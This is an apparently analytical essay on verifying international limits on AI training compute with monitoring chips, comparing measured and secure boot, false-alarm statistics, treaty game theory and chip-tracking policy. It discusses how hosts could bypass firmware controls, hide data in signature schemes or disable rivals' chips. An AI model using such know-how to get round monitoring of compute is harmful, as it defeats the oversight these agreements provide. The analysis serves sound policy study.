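They consider the network card the most promising place for engineers outside the chip companies to do this. A network card doesn't carry the traffic inside a rack, where up to 72 of Nvidia's recent chips communicate over their own links. If the example cluster used such racks and every monitor shut down, each group of 72 chips could still work on its own. At the cluster's normal speed per chip, one group would need about 110 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Cutting the network would therefore be enough to stop a large run, unless the host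 replaced the monitored cards with ordinary ones. To prevent that, the enclosure has to protect the card as well as the chip.

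## Which design is more likely to cause a false accusation?

Measured boot is more likely to lead a verifier to accuse an honest host, because a harmless change to a chip's firmware can look like tampering. But it also produces records that can clear the host afterwards. Secure boot gives the verifier fewer changes to misread. When secure boot fails, the chip tends not to start, and the host may then accuse the signing authority of sabotage.

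### Innocent mismatches

A mismatch can have several innocent causes, which tend to leave different patterns.

| Innocent cause | Likely pattern in the reports | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved update whose reference value nobody registered | Many chips report the same unknown hash at once | Compiling the update's source code gives that hash |
| A changed setting | The code matches, but the log entry for the settings differs | Reversing the change restores the old value |
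| A repair | One chip changes after a technician's visit | The maker of the new part supplies the same hash |
| A faulty part | One chip reports a hash that no known file produces | Replacing the part ends the mismatch |
| The verifier's own error | Every chip reports the correct hash, but the verifier's list is wrong | Another party checks the same reports against its own list |

A dishonest host would offer the same explanations, so the last column matters more than the host's word. A claimed repair is probably the best cover story, because it involves few chips and leaves little for an outsider to check.

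Human mistakes would probably cause more mismatches than physical faults would. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found between one and thirty random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. If each monitoring chip counts as one device, 100,000 chips running all year would together have between 1 and 26 such errors, and few of those would occur while a chip was loading its firmware.

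### Refused firmware and silent chips

Secure boot can give both sides grounds for a false accusation when it rejects legitimate firmware. Suppose an update needs three signatures, and a technician copies it to the host's largest data centre before the third signer, a rival of the host, has signed it. The 3,000 chips there reject the update and halt. The host sees its most important site stop working because a rival's signature is missing, which looks like sabotage. If the chips log what they rejected, the verifier sees 3,000 attempts to load improperly signed firmware, which looks like tampering.

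Under both designs, a silent chip may or may not be a sign of cheating, and innocent silences would be much more common than innocent mismatches. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day at the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run. If only one in ten of these silenced a monitoring chip, the verifier would have about 2,000 silences a year to explain.

The host may not want to explain every outage. War on the Rocks points out that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An honest host might therefore give vague answers about its broken chips, and these would look suspicious.

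### One mismatch or a thousand

Even rare innocent mismatches can produce regular false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 chips each report once a day and one report in a million contains an innocent mismatch. The verifier would receive 36.5 million reports a year and could expect about 36 false alarms, or three a month, from a host that never cheats.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that the host is cheating once the verifier has seen some evidence:

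P(cheating | evidence) = P(evidence | cheating) × P(cheating) / P(evidence)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(evidence) is the chance of seeing the evidence whether or not the host is cheating. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the host is tampering with its chips. It expects a tampering host to let at least one mismatch slip through on half of all days, while an honest host has at least one on 9.5% of days. After a day with a mismatch, the chance of cheating is:

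(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.095 × 0.99) ≈ 5%

That is five times the original figure, but it still leaves a 95% chance that the host is honest.

An honest host averages one mismatch every ten days. If faults occurred independently, the chance of a thousand mismatches in one day would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the verifier could be practically certain that something other than random faults had caused them.

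But that cause could be a single unregistered update, which would produce a thousand mismatches as easily as one. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that a tampering host produces a thousand mismatches on a given day.

| Evidence seen in one day | Chance if the host is honest | Chance if the host is cheating | Suspicion afterwards, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mismatch | 9.5% | 50% | 5% |
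| 1,000 mismatches, if all faults are independent | Practically zero | 5% | Practically 100% |
| 1,000 mismatches, if someone forgets to register an update twice a year | 0.55% | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 mismatches, if this happens once in ten years | 0.03% | 5% | 65% |

If people often forget to register updates, a thousand mismatches are little stronger evidence of cheating than one. A rule against installing an update before every party has registered its reference value would therefore make later evidence much stronger. It would also make it easy to test the innocent explanation, that someone forgot to register an update, because the parties could compile the update and compare its hash with the one on the thousand chips.

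Reports from a single chip aren't independent. If the chip measures its firmware only at start-up, one bad start-up produces the same mismatch in every daily report until someone restarts the chip. A verifier that counted ten days of these reports as ten separate pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the strength of the case against the host.

### Evidence that neither side could have forged

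Suppose the verifier shows a third government a report of a mismatch, and the host replies that the verifier invented it. If the chip and the verifier authenticate reports with a shared secret key, either could have produced the report, so the third government can't rule out the host's claim. A digital signature is better evidence because the verifier can check it but can't produce it. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a paper from Sandia, recommends public-key methods for agreements with many parties, such as the nuclear test ban.

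Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, worked on this problem for equipment that would be placed in a host country to monitor its compliance with a nuclear test ban. The host wanted to read each message before it left the country, to check it for secrets. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains why one key can't satisfy both sides. If the same key encrypts and decrypts messages, a host that has it in advance can also forge them. If the host receives the key only afterwards, it has to let each message leave before reading it. With separate keys, the host can be given only the decryption key, so it can read every message in advance but can't forge one that the verifier would accept.

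This protects the verifier from the host, but the host still has to worry about the verifier, because whoever holds the encryption key could forge a report of a violation. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. No party has to keep any of the data secret from the others. A forgery would go undetected only if all the parties took part in it, so outside arbiters can be confident that the data are authentic.

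A monitoring chip could use the same idea by containing two small signing blocks, one from each side, and a report would count only with both signatures. The host couldn't fake a clean report, nor the verifier a mismatch, without the other side's key. Adding a block from a third state would help if the host published its own key to disown an embarrassing report, because a forger would still need the keys of both the verifier and the third state.

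Simmons called the result a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the equipment itself works and that any cheating involves the data it produces. Treaty designers can't assume this for a monitoring chip, because altered firmware could send a false count to both signing blocks, and both would sign it. Measured boot partly addresses this by including the firmware's hash in the signed report. A host could also withhold a report it disliked by stopping its own block from signing, and the verifier would again receive no report.

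Simmons also gave hosts a reason to distrust the signatures themselves. Some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message, so a chip could hide information in its choice of signature. In two schemes he analysed, the hidden message could be as long as the open one, and detecting it would be as hard for an outsider as breaking the scheme. If 100,000 chips each hid 256 bits a day, they would leak about 3.2 megabytes daily. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal algorithms. Hosts would have good reason to insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, which would close this channel.

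### The Kara Sea earthquake

In 1997 the United States wrongly suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test, although data pointing to an earthquake were available almost from the start. On 16 August a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 occurred under the Kara Sea, in the Arctic, roughly 100 kilometres from Russia's test site on the island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. A prototype of the treaty's data centre, in Arlington, Virginia, automatically placed the tremor at sea within about an hour, according to Richards and Kim (1997).

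US intelligence analysts reached a different conclusion, partly because satellite photographs from 14 and 16 August had, by coincidence, shown activity at the test site that one analyst called "a dead ringer" for a nuclear test. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) reports that a committee chaired by the CIA threw out the signals from Russian and Swedish stations, saying that their sensors weren't properly calibrated. The committee decided that the tremor had probably happened at sea but could have happened at the test site. The alert sent to senior officials on 18 August left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian nuclear test.

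Two days later the United States formally complained to Russia, which denied the accusation and demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL. On 21 August the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal told the Pentagon that the tremor was at least 100 kilometres from the test site. American newspapers were still reporting the suspicion a week later (Sykes 1997, *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*).

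The most useful evidence came from KEV, a Finnish station outside the treaty's network. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast compression waves and slower shear waves, and the delay between their arrivals grows with distance. At KEV the delay was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990, so the tremor must have been at least 80 kilometres from the test site, according to *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998). Another Finnish station, which the United States did use, couldn't be used to detect this difference because it was almost equally far from the tremor and the test site. The shear waves at KEV were also too strong for an explosion, and an aftershock followed about four hours later.

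The treaty's nearest station, in northern Norway, would normally have helped to identify the tremor, but it recorded nothing that day because it was under repair after a power surge.

On 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, the CIA (1997) stated that it was not nuclear and was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity at the test site, but wouldn't say whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Sykes argues that once the allegation had gone up the chain of command, senior officials found it hard to admit that it was false. They should have been cautious, because by Sykes's count this was the fourth of five small seismic events near Novaya Zemlya since 1986 that the US Defense Department had treated as suspicious or problematic, and detailed study had identified every one as an earthquake.

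The same mistakes could happen with monitoring chips. A verifier could copy the wrong reference value into an alert, or see an innocent mismatch just as a host began a large but lawful training run. Russia benefited from data that scientists in several countries could examine. Under measured boot, a host could publish the signed report and event log and let other states repeat the calculation, while a host with a silent chip would have nothing comparable to publish.

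In a more recent case, there was too little evidence for the United States to prove its accusation or for China to disprove it. In February 2026 a US official said that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The official relied on a signal of magnitude 2.75 from one station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the Chinese test site. China denied carrying out the test. A Norwegian expert told NPR that the signal was consistent with an explosion but too weak to rule out a natural event (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The test-ban organisation said its network could detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more and that this signal was far below that level (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*).

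### What to do about an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, in roughly increasing order of severity. The two boot designs supply different evidence for each.

| Response | Evidence from measured boot | Evidence from secure boot |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | The unknown hash and the stage that produced it | The rejected file's hash, if the chip logged it; otherwise only silence |
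| Investigate the suspicious site or chips | A list of every chip that reported the same hash | A list of silent chips, most of them probably just broken |
| Use more intrusive checks | The hash of the code that inspectors need to see | A copy of the rejected file, if the chip kept one |
| Demand a precautionary pause | Reports that the operation count has stopped rising | The same count, if the chip still reports; signed firmware could also enforce the pause |
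| Apply part of a penalty | A history of unexplained mismatches | A history of rejected files, if the chip logged them |

Clarification should resolve most innocent mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite arms control studies that recommend a permanent expert commission for this purpose. If the host says it installed an update, the commission can compile the code and check the claim within hours. Under secure boot without a log, the host can only say that the chip broke.

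If doubts remain, the verifier can investigate more closely, for example by temporarily sampling more chips at the suspicious site. The expense gives the host a reason to keep good records. More intrusive checks reveal more of the host's secrets. These might include tests that reveal more than a yes or no, or having people inspect the host's records directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the host's own staff and let the verifier's inspectors read the host's code only if that failed. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, so an innocent mismatch could lead to demands for access that the host never agreed to.

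A precautionary pause stops any violation on the declared chips while the verifier investigates, but it is expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, pausing 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. If clearing the host took 80 days, as long as the CIA took to rule out a nuclear test in 1997, the pause would cost $384 million. Baker and colleagues reserve this step for extreme cases.

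Partial penalties are meant to deter a host from breaking the agreement through a series of small, ambiguous violations, but they also punish honest hosts. Suppose clarification resolves 90% of the 36 false alarms a year, and each of the rest brings a tenth of the full penalty. A host that never cheated would still receive more than a third of the full penalty every year. Such a rule would be fair only if innocent mismatches were much rarer or nearly all could be explained.

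### How many false alarms to accept

Inspection games are a branch of game theory that the mathematicians Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty applied to nuclear safeguards. An inspector chooses how much evidence should trigger an alarm, knowing that the inspected party will consider this threshold when deciding whether to cheat. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

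Suppose the verifier accuses the host whenever the number of mismatches in a month reaches a set threshold. An honest host averages three a month, as in the earlier example, and a cheating host averages ten. The figure of ten is invented, and the calculation assumes that mismatches occur independently.

| Mismatches that trigger an accusation | Honest host accused in a month | Cheating host accused in a month | Difference |
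|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% | 99% | 64 points |
| 6 or more | 8% | 93% | 85 points |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 78% | 77 points |
| 10 or more | 0.1% | 54% | 54 points |
| 12 or more | 0.007% | 30% | 30 points |

The difference matters because a host that expects punishment even when it is honest has less reason to be honest. The earlier condition for deterrence therefore has to subtract the chance of a false accusation, α, from the chance of detection, p. If other states always respond, with L the loss they cause and G the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay if:

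(p − α) × L > G

Lowering the threshold from six mismatches to four catches a few more violators, but it weakens deterrence because an honest host would be accused about every three months. If an accusation harms a host five times as much as cheating benefits it, cheating is deterred when a cheating host's chance of being accused is 20 percentage points higher than an honest host's. The verifier could then announce a threshold of 12 and still deter cheating, even though it would miss most violations in any one month. If other states would respond to only half of accusations, the difference would have to be 40 points, and a threshold of 10 would be safer.

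A host that knows the threshold could try to stay just below it by altering fewer chips at a time. Random inspections and partial penalties would make this harder. Unregistered updates would also make the calculation inaccurate, so the verifier should group mismatches with the same hash and count each group as one incident.

Under secure boot without a log of rejected firmware, the verifier would have to apply a threshold to the number of silent chips instead. At 2,000 innocent silences a year, an honest host would average about 167 a month, typically varying by about 13 from month to month. Seven more silent chips, the difference between the cheating and honest hosts in the table, would be too few to stand out from that variation. A threshold low enough to catch them would also lead to accusations against an honest host in about a third of months.

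## How does each design affect escalation between rival states?

A state that suspects its rival of cheating must decide whether to keep restraining itself. It risks letting a cheating rival build a lead if it waits, and starting a race that neither side wanted if it acts on a false suspicion. Chip design affects this decision because it influences how soon each state learns of a violation and whether it can respond with its own chips.

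*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that could use FlexHEG monitors. In a verification-based agreement, the chips provide proof of what they have done but do not block forbidden training runs. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and any change to the rules needs signatures from all or most of the participants.

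### The stability model

Aarne and Petrie model two major states or blocs, each of which can keep to the agreement or defect by secretly breaking it. Once one side discovers the other's defection, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The race ends either with one side dominant or in a catastrophe for both, such as a war between them or AI systems that nobody controls.

Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each player. U(W) is the value of winning the race on the same scale, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if defecting first is worth less than keeping to it:

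U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo, the first defector has a 75% chance of winning, and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times the status quo, so it is slightly better than not defecting. The break-even chance of winning is 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

A greater risk of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable, while a bigger prize or a better chance of winning makes it less stable. The paper's main text reverses the effect of the prize by giving 1.5 as the minimum value of winning, U(W), when it should be the maximum, as in the appendix. However, the appendix wrongly gives 1/U(W) as the risk of catastrophe above which defecting is never worthwhile, however good the first defector's chances. The condition gives 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% rather than 67% for a prize of 1.5.

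Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at 2 to 10, while a state content with its present position would value it at close to 1. For the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

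The result depends heavily on these judgments. If winning is worth 2, the break-even chance falls to 56%, and it returns to 75% only if the risk of catastrophe is about a third. Aarne and Petrie also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the break-even chance in the original case would fall from 74% to 70%.

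### Why the freedom to retaliate can help

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, provided it deals with the risks that led states to sign it. If one state detects a violation by the other, it can immediately drop its own restraint, so the violator's head start lasts only as long as detection takes. This keeps the violator's chance of winning fairly close to 50%.

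When chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly prepared a bypass can train freely while its rival's chips remain restricted. The rival must develop its own bypass or get new rules signed, which may require the violator's signature.

Suppose each state has a 20,000-chip cluster like the one in the earlier example, and one discovers after a week that the other is cheating. Under verification, the violator has gained a lead of about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Under enforced rules, if the innocent state needs another 90 days to unlock its chips, the lead grows to 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 14 times as much. If the violator had a 55% chance of winning with the smaller lead and an 80% chance with the larger one, defecting would be worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under enforced rules.

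However, the model assumes the violator can defect. Under enforced rules, a state can defect only if it finds a bypass. If it had a one-in-ten chance of finding one, the rules would hold nine times out of ten even if the state wanted to break them. The kind of bypass would also affect how quickly the state built a lead, since opening chips one by one would be slow, but a firmware flaw could unlock thousands at once.

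An honest state might also develop a bypass as insurance against being left behind. Its rival's intelligence services would have trouble distinguishing this from preparation to cheat.

A state that makes its own chips could still leave a treaty with enforced rules by producing unrestricted ones, but this would be gradual, so other states would have time to react. Enforced rules also give a state that is falling behind in AI a lasting say in how others use the technology. Without that, Aarne and Petrie warn, such a state might feel pressure to use its military strength while it still has an advantage.

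A verification-based agreement can collapse overnight, because both sides would still have large amounts of unrestricted computing that they could immediately turn to the dangerous work they had given up. Fear of such a collapse could discourage defection, which would make the agreement less likely to fail, although a failure would be more dangerous. For example, if a collapse raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, defecting with a 55% chance of winning would be worth 0.66 instead of 0.74.

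### Striking first out of fear

The stability condition assumes that each state expects the other to comply. In a crisis, a state may fear that its rival is about to defect and consider going first. If q is the chance that the rival will defect, and V is the value of being the second to defect, waiting is worth:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × V

With Aarne and Petrie's payoffs, V = U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W | D)). The table uses their values of 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom), and assumes that a state that goes first takes the head start for itself.

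| First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting first | Value of defecting second | Suspicion above which going first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 65% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 23% |
| 70% | 0.95 | 0.41 | 9% |
| 75% | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0% |

At 70%, the agreement still passes the stability test, but a state that saw even a one-in-ten chance of betrayal would do better to defect first. At 55%, defecting first would be better only if the state thought betrayal more likely than not. Shortening the head start therefore helps an agreement survive a crisis more than the stability test suggests.

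### How quickly would states detect a violation?

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which enforced rules would be more stable. If a state could gain a decisive advantage or cause catastrophic damage by briefly breaking the rules, its rival's retaliation would come too late to matter. They consider this implausible at present because near-real-time verification might leave the violator only a few hours.

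Near-real-time verification is a lot to assume, because Baker and colleagues expect that monitoring on or near the chips could still be circumvented for now. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering could be used sooner, but it isn't clear how well they would work, and an informant may take months to come forward.

Hidden chips are another reason for doubt. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. The estimate is very uncertain, because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. No treaty covered those chips, and nobody has shown that they ended up in one place. But 450,000 chips working together at the speed used in the earlier example would perform 10²⁶ operations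 in less than a week.

After a state detects a violation, its government still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. If detection and the decision each took a month, the violator would have a lead of about 60 days under verification and 150 days under enforced rules that took 90 days to unlock. The longer lead would be only 2.5 times the shorter one, compared with 14 times if the response came within a week.

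A faster response also makes a false alarm more dangerous. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a race from an equal start is worth 0.675 to each side. If there were a 10% chance that a mistaken accusation would end the agreement, complying would be worth about 0.97, and the violator's break-even chance would fall from 74% to 72%. This would change the incentive to cheat only slightly, but a mistaken accusation that ended the agreement would still start a dangerous race.

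### What carries over to firmware

Aarne and Petrie compare enforcing a limit on training with verifying it, rather than secure boot with measured boot. Their argument still leads to a useful question about firmware: how soon can a state lift its own restrictions once it learns that its rival has cheated?

| Firmware protection | What approved firmware does about the training limit | When the innocent state can respond with its own large run |
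|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Reports the operation count | At once |
| Secure boot | Halts the run | After the signing authority approves new firmware, or the state finds a bypass |
| Measured boot | Reports the operation count | At once |
| Measured boot | Halts the run | After installing firmware without the limit, perhaps within hours |

Secure boot alone doesn't prevent a state from retaliating with a large training run. If the approved firmware only counts operations, the state can start the run without changing the firmware. Combining secure boot with firmware that halts training would delay the run.

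Under measured boot, a host can openly replace the firmware that enforces a limit. This weakens the limit, but it is useful in this model because an innocent state can release its own chips quickly, and the other side can see from the changed measurements that it has done so.

The two designs also differ in how long the violator's lead can grow unnoticed. With measured boot, an accurate measurement would reveal the violation at the next report, which reduces the gain from cheating first. A failure of secure boot may stay hidden for much longer.

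But an innocent mismatch could also make a state more suspicious. In the earlier example of false alarms, one mismatch raised the verifier's suspicion from 1% to 5%, and a thousand on one day could raise it to 65%. If a government treated those figures as the chance that its rival was about to defect, a 5% suspicion would justify going first only in the bottom row of the table on striking first, and a 65% suspicion would justify it in every row except the top one.

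### The power to stop another state's chips

Enforcement can be automatic or discretionary. Automatic enforcement applies the same rule to every chip, such as halting any run that reaches 10²⁶ operations. Discretionary enforcement lets an authority decide whose chips may run, for example by granting or refusing offline licences.

An automatic halt is less likely to look like a hostile act, because no official chose the target or the moment. But the chip has to identify forbidden work from technical information alone. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this will always be possible, since a computation's harm can depend on how people later use its results. An authority can use its judgment in such cases. It can also refuse licences to chips that a state reports as lost, which would reassure others that the state hadn't moved them to a secret data centre.

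States can also use that judgment for coercion. Suppose firmware expires every three months and every major power must sign its replacement. During a dispute over trade or territory, one power could refuse to sign until the others gave way. The host would know when its chips would stop, and might rush to finish a forbidden run or try a bypass before then. Aarne and Petrie warn of a worse case, in which a state finds a bypass for its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

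Secure boot lets the signing authority stop a chip from working only if approved firmware expires or can be revoked. Otherwise, the authority can block new versions but can't stop the old one from running. Measured boot doesn't let outsiders stop a chip unless the treaty adds a licence that depends on the chip's report matching the approved firmware.

Some states might want this power to exist, provided both sides had it. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing. They don't expect either side to do so regularly, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to do it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening sabotage. The balance would fail if one side secretly found a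 way to ignore the other's order, because only its rival would then be vulnerable.

The effect of a stolen key depends on what the key does. If chips stop when they receive a signed order, a thief could shut down a country's AI computing. Because the signature would be genuine, that country might blame the rival that held the key. Investigators could confirm which key signed the order, but not who used it. If chips need a signed licence to continue operating, a thief could use the key only to keep them running. An attacker who wanted to stop them would have to destroy the key or prevent new licences from reaching the chips.

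A licensing system could also stop chips by accident during a crisis. If two states cut off communications, licences might expire because nobody could deliver new ones. The host would see its computers failing as relations broke down, and might conclude that an attack had begun.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) consider the related problem of how to shut down an AI system that is causing harm. They point out that an intervention could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and that a broader one may cause more disruption. Before giving an order, officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would stop it, and contact whoever controls that measure. They would also need a way to check that it had worked. These questions are hard to answer even within one country, and under a treaty officials might have to get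 the answers from a government they suspected of cheating.

Kill switches are common in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt dangerous processes. The company that loses production in a shutdown usually also benefits from avoiding an explosion. But a state with a kill switch for a rival's data centres would lose little by using it.

### China, Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

China has already objected to a much weaker form of outside control. In 2025 its top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location-tracking features could act as backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied this, according to the broadcaster TRT World. Nvidia was then developing software to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with its servers. It said that customers would install the software themselves, and that the software would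 help data centres monitor the health and inventory of their chips.

Security specialists told the broadcaster that location checks needn't compromise a chip's security or its owner's secrets. But China didn't need proof of a backdoor to be concerned. A government that can't inspect a foreign company's hardware and firmware has to consider what the company, or the government it answers to, could make the chips do later.

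On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that tracking through its Fleet Intelligence system is now compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in GPU computing. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 processors and lets customers verify their identity and location for US government audits. The system is still used for monitoring, and Nvidia hasn't announced that it will disable chips. But a host state could reasonably cite the requirement as an example of how terms can change after a customer has bought the hardware.

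The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that banned users have obtained them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip among the permitted methods. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

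The bill had not become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating revised language for the annual defence bill, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

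The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require chip security mechanisms. The bill's definition of these mechanisms, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), includes any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" as well as physical measures such as audits. Their stated purpose is to detect whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but the definition would do little to reassure a government worried about what foreign firmware might do.

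CSET's research supports treating chip tracking as a means of detection. Tavenner reports that CSET researchers compared inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip. Only physical inspections and ping-based location met their standards for security, accuracy, repeatability and independent checking. The ping method times a signal's round trip between a trusted server and the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The researchers expect tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to prevent it.

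With a single firmware update, the same measurement that tracks chips might also be used to shut them down. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would stop working if they couldn't confirm that they were close enough to an authorised server. The server's owner could shut down all of these chips in a region but couldn't single out one customer there.

In the dispute over Nvidia's chips, the United States restricts China's access to the hardware, and Nvidia is subject to US law. The parties to a treaty, by contrast, could inspect a shared design before agreeing to use it. China's reaction is good evidence that states will look for hidden control in a rival's hardware, but weaker evidence that they would refuse hardware they had helped to design.

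### Safeguards and their costs

Multi-party approval would keep one state from changing the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every major power to sign a new ruleset, which protects each of them from rules aimed at its own industry. This makes the rules slow to change, and the state most willing to take risks can block a restriction that all the others want. A k-of-n scheme, which requires only some of the powers to sign, would avoid this, but they expect major powers to insist on a veto.

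To keep a veto from shutting everything down, the states could allow a smaller number of signatures to extend existing firmware. Choosing that number is difficult. Suppose three powers agree on version 8, which has stricter rules than version 7. If an extension needs only one signature, a state could secretly extend version 7 and keep using it in some of its data centres. If it needs two, two states could let the third's firmware expire. If it needs all three, any one of them can stop everyone's chips.

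Attestation would help because chips could prove that they had installed version 8, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to version 7. In this case, measured boot makes it safer to share control over secure boot. A state could still claim that some of its chips were lost and couldn't report. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each power's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the power couldn't secretly approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

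Multi-party approval can also protect licences. If a chip could run on a licence from any one of several major states, it would stop only if all of them refused. This would prevent one rival from shutting down another's data centres. But a major state that could issue its own licences would never have to stop running its chips, so the system would restrain only smaller states and private companies.

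Two blocs that didn't trust each other's hardware could each supply a monitoring processor, with every operation passing through both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device could lock down if the two processors' results didn't match, so that neither bloc could secretly use a backdoor to break the rules. However, either bloc could then trigger the lockdown by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

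A guaranteed baseline of computing would limit the damage from any of these disputes. When its firmware expired, a chip would fall back on permanent rules that allowed some computing whatever the signing powers decided. Small clusters with slow connections could run anything, and larger ones could keep using AI models that the parties had already approved. A host would know that a rival couldn't shut down its hospitals' or banks' AI services by refusing to sign new firmware.

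Suppose the baseline let groups of 256 chips work without restriction. At the speeds in the earlier example, one group would need about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, after four years the same group could train an equally capable model in under five months. The parties couldn't tighten a permanent baseline without removing the assurance it gave the host. Aarne and Petrie also expect such a baseline to be very hard to build into early hardware, and they doubt that a major power would accept one that shut it out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

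The parties could narrow the dispute by using different chips for research and for everyday services. A veto would then apply only to the research chips, so a shutdown would be less dangerous for the public. However, the parties would need a reliable way to stop anyone from using the service chips for research.

The parties could also agree that rules may only become looser. They could do this simply by making updates voluntary, since a host would install only those that gave it more freedom. The host would then have no reason to fear that a later update would turn monitoring firmware into an off-switch. But the parties would have to start with strict rules and couldn't tighten them in response to new dangers, and a host could refuse an update that fixed a flaw it was exploiting.

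## What happens when the host state openly stops complying?

A host that decides to leave a treaty can expel the inspectors, disconnect the monitoring chips from the outside network and keep all its AI processors. Arms control specialists call an open and rapid move beyond a treaty's limits a breakout. Fear of detection no longer restrains such a host, so its progress depends on what the chips still prevent and what other states do.

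### Day 1, day 30 and day 90

Suppose the host of the 20,000-chip cluster leaves the treaty on the day its largest training run reaches the limit of 10²⁶ operations. It wants to continue the run to 1.5 × 10²⁶, which would take another 72 days at full speed. In each design below, the approved firmware halts a run at the limit, the AI chips can't work without their monitors, and nothing destroys a chip that the host tampers with. In the third design, firmware expires after three months, the example lifetime that Aarne and Petrie give, and the host has just installed a new version.

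| Design | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
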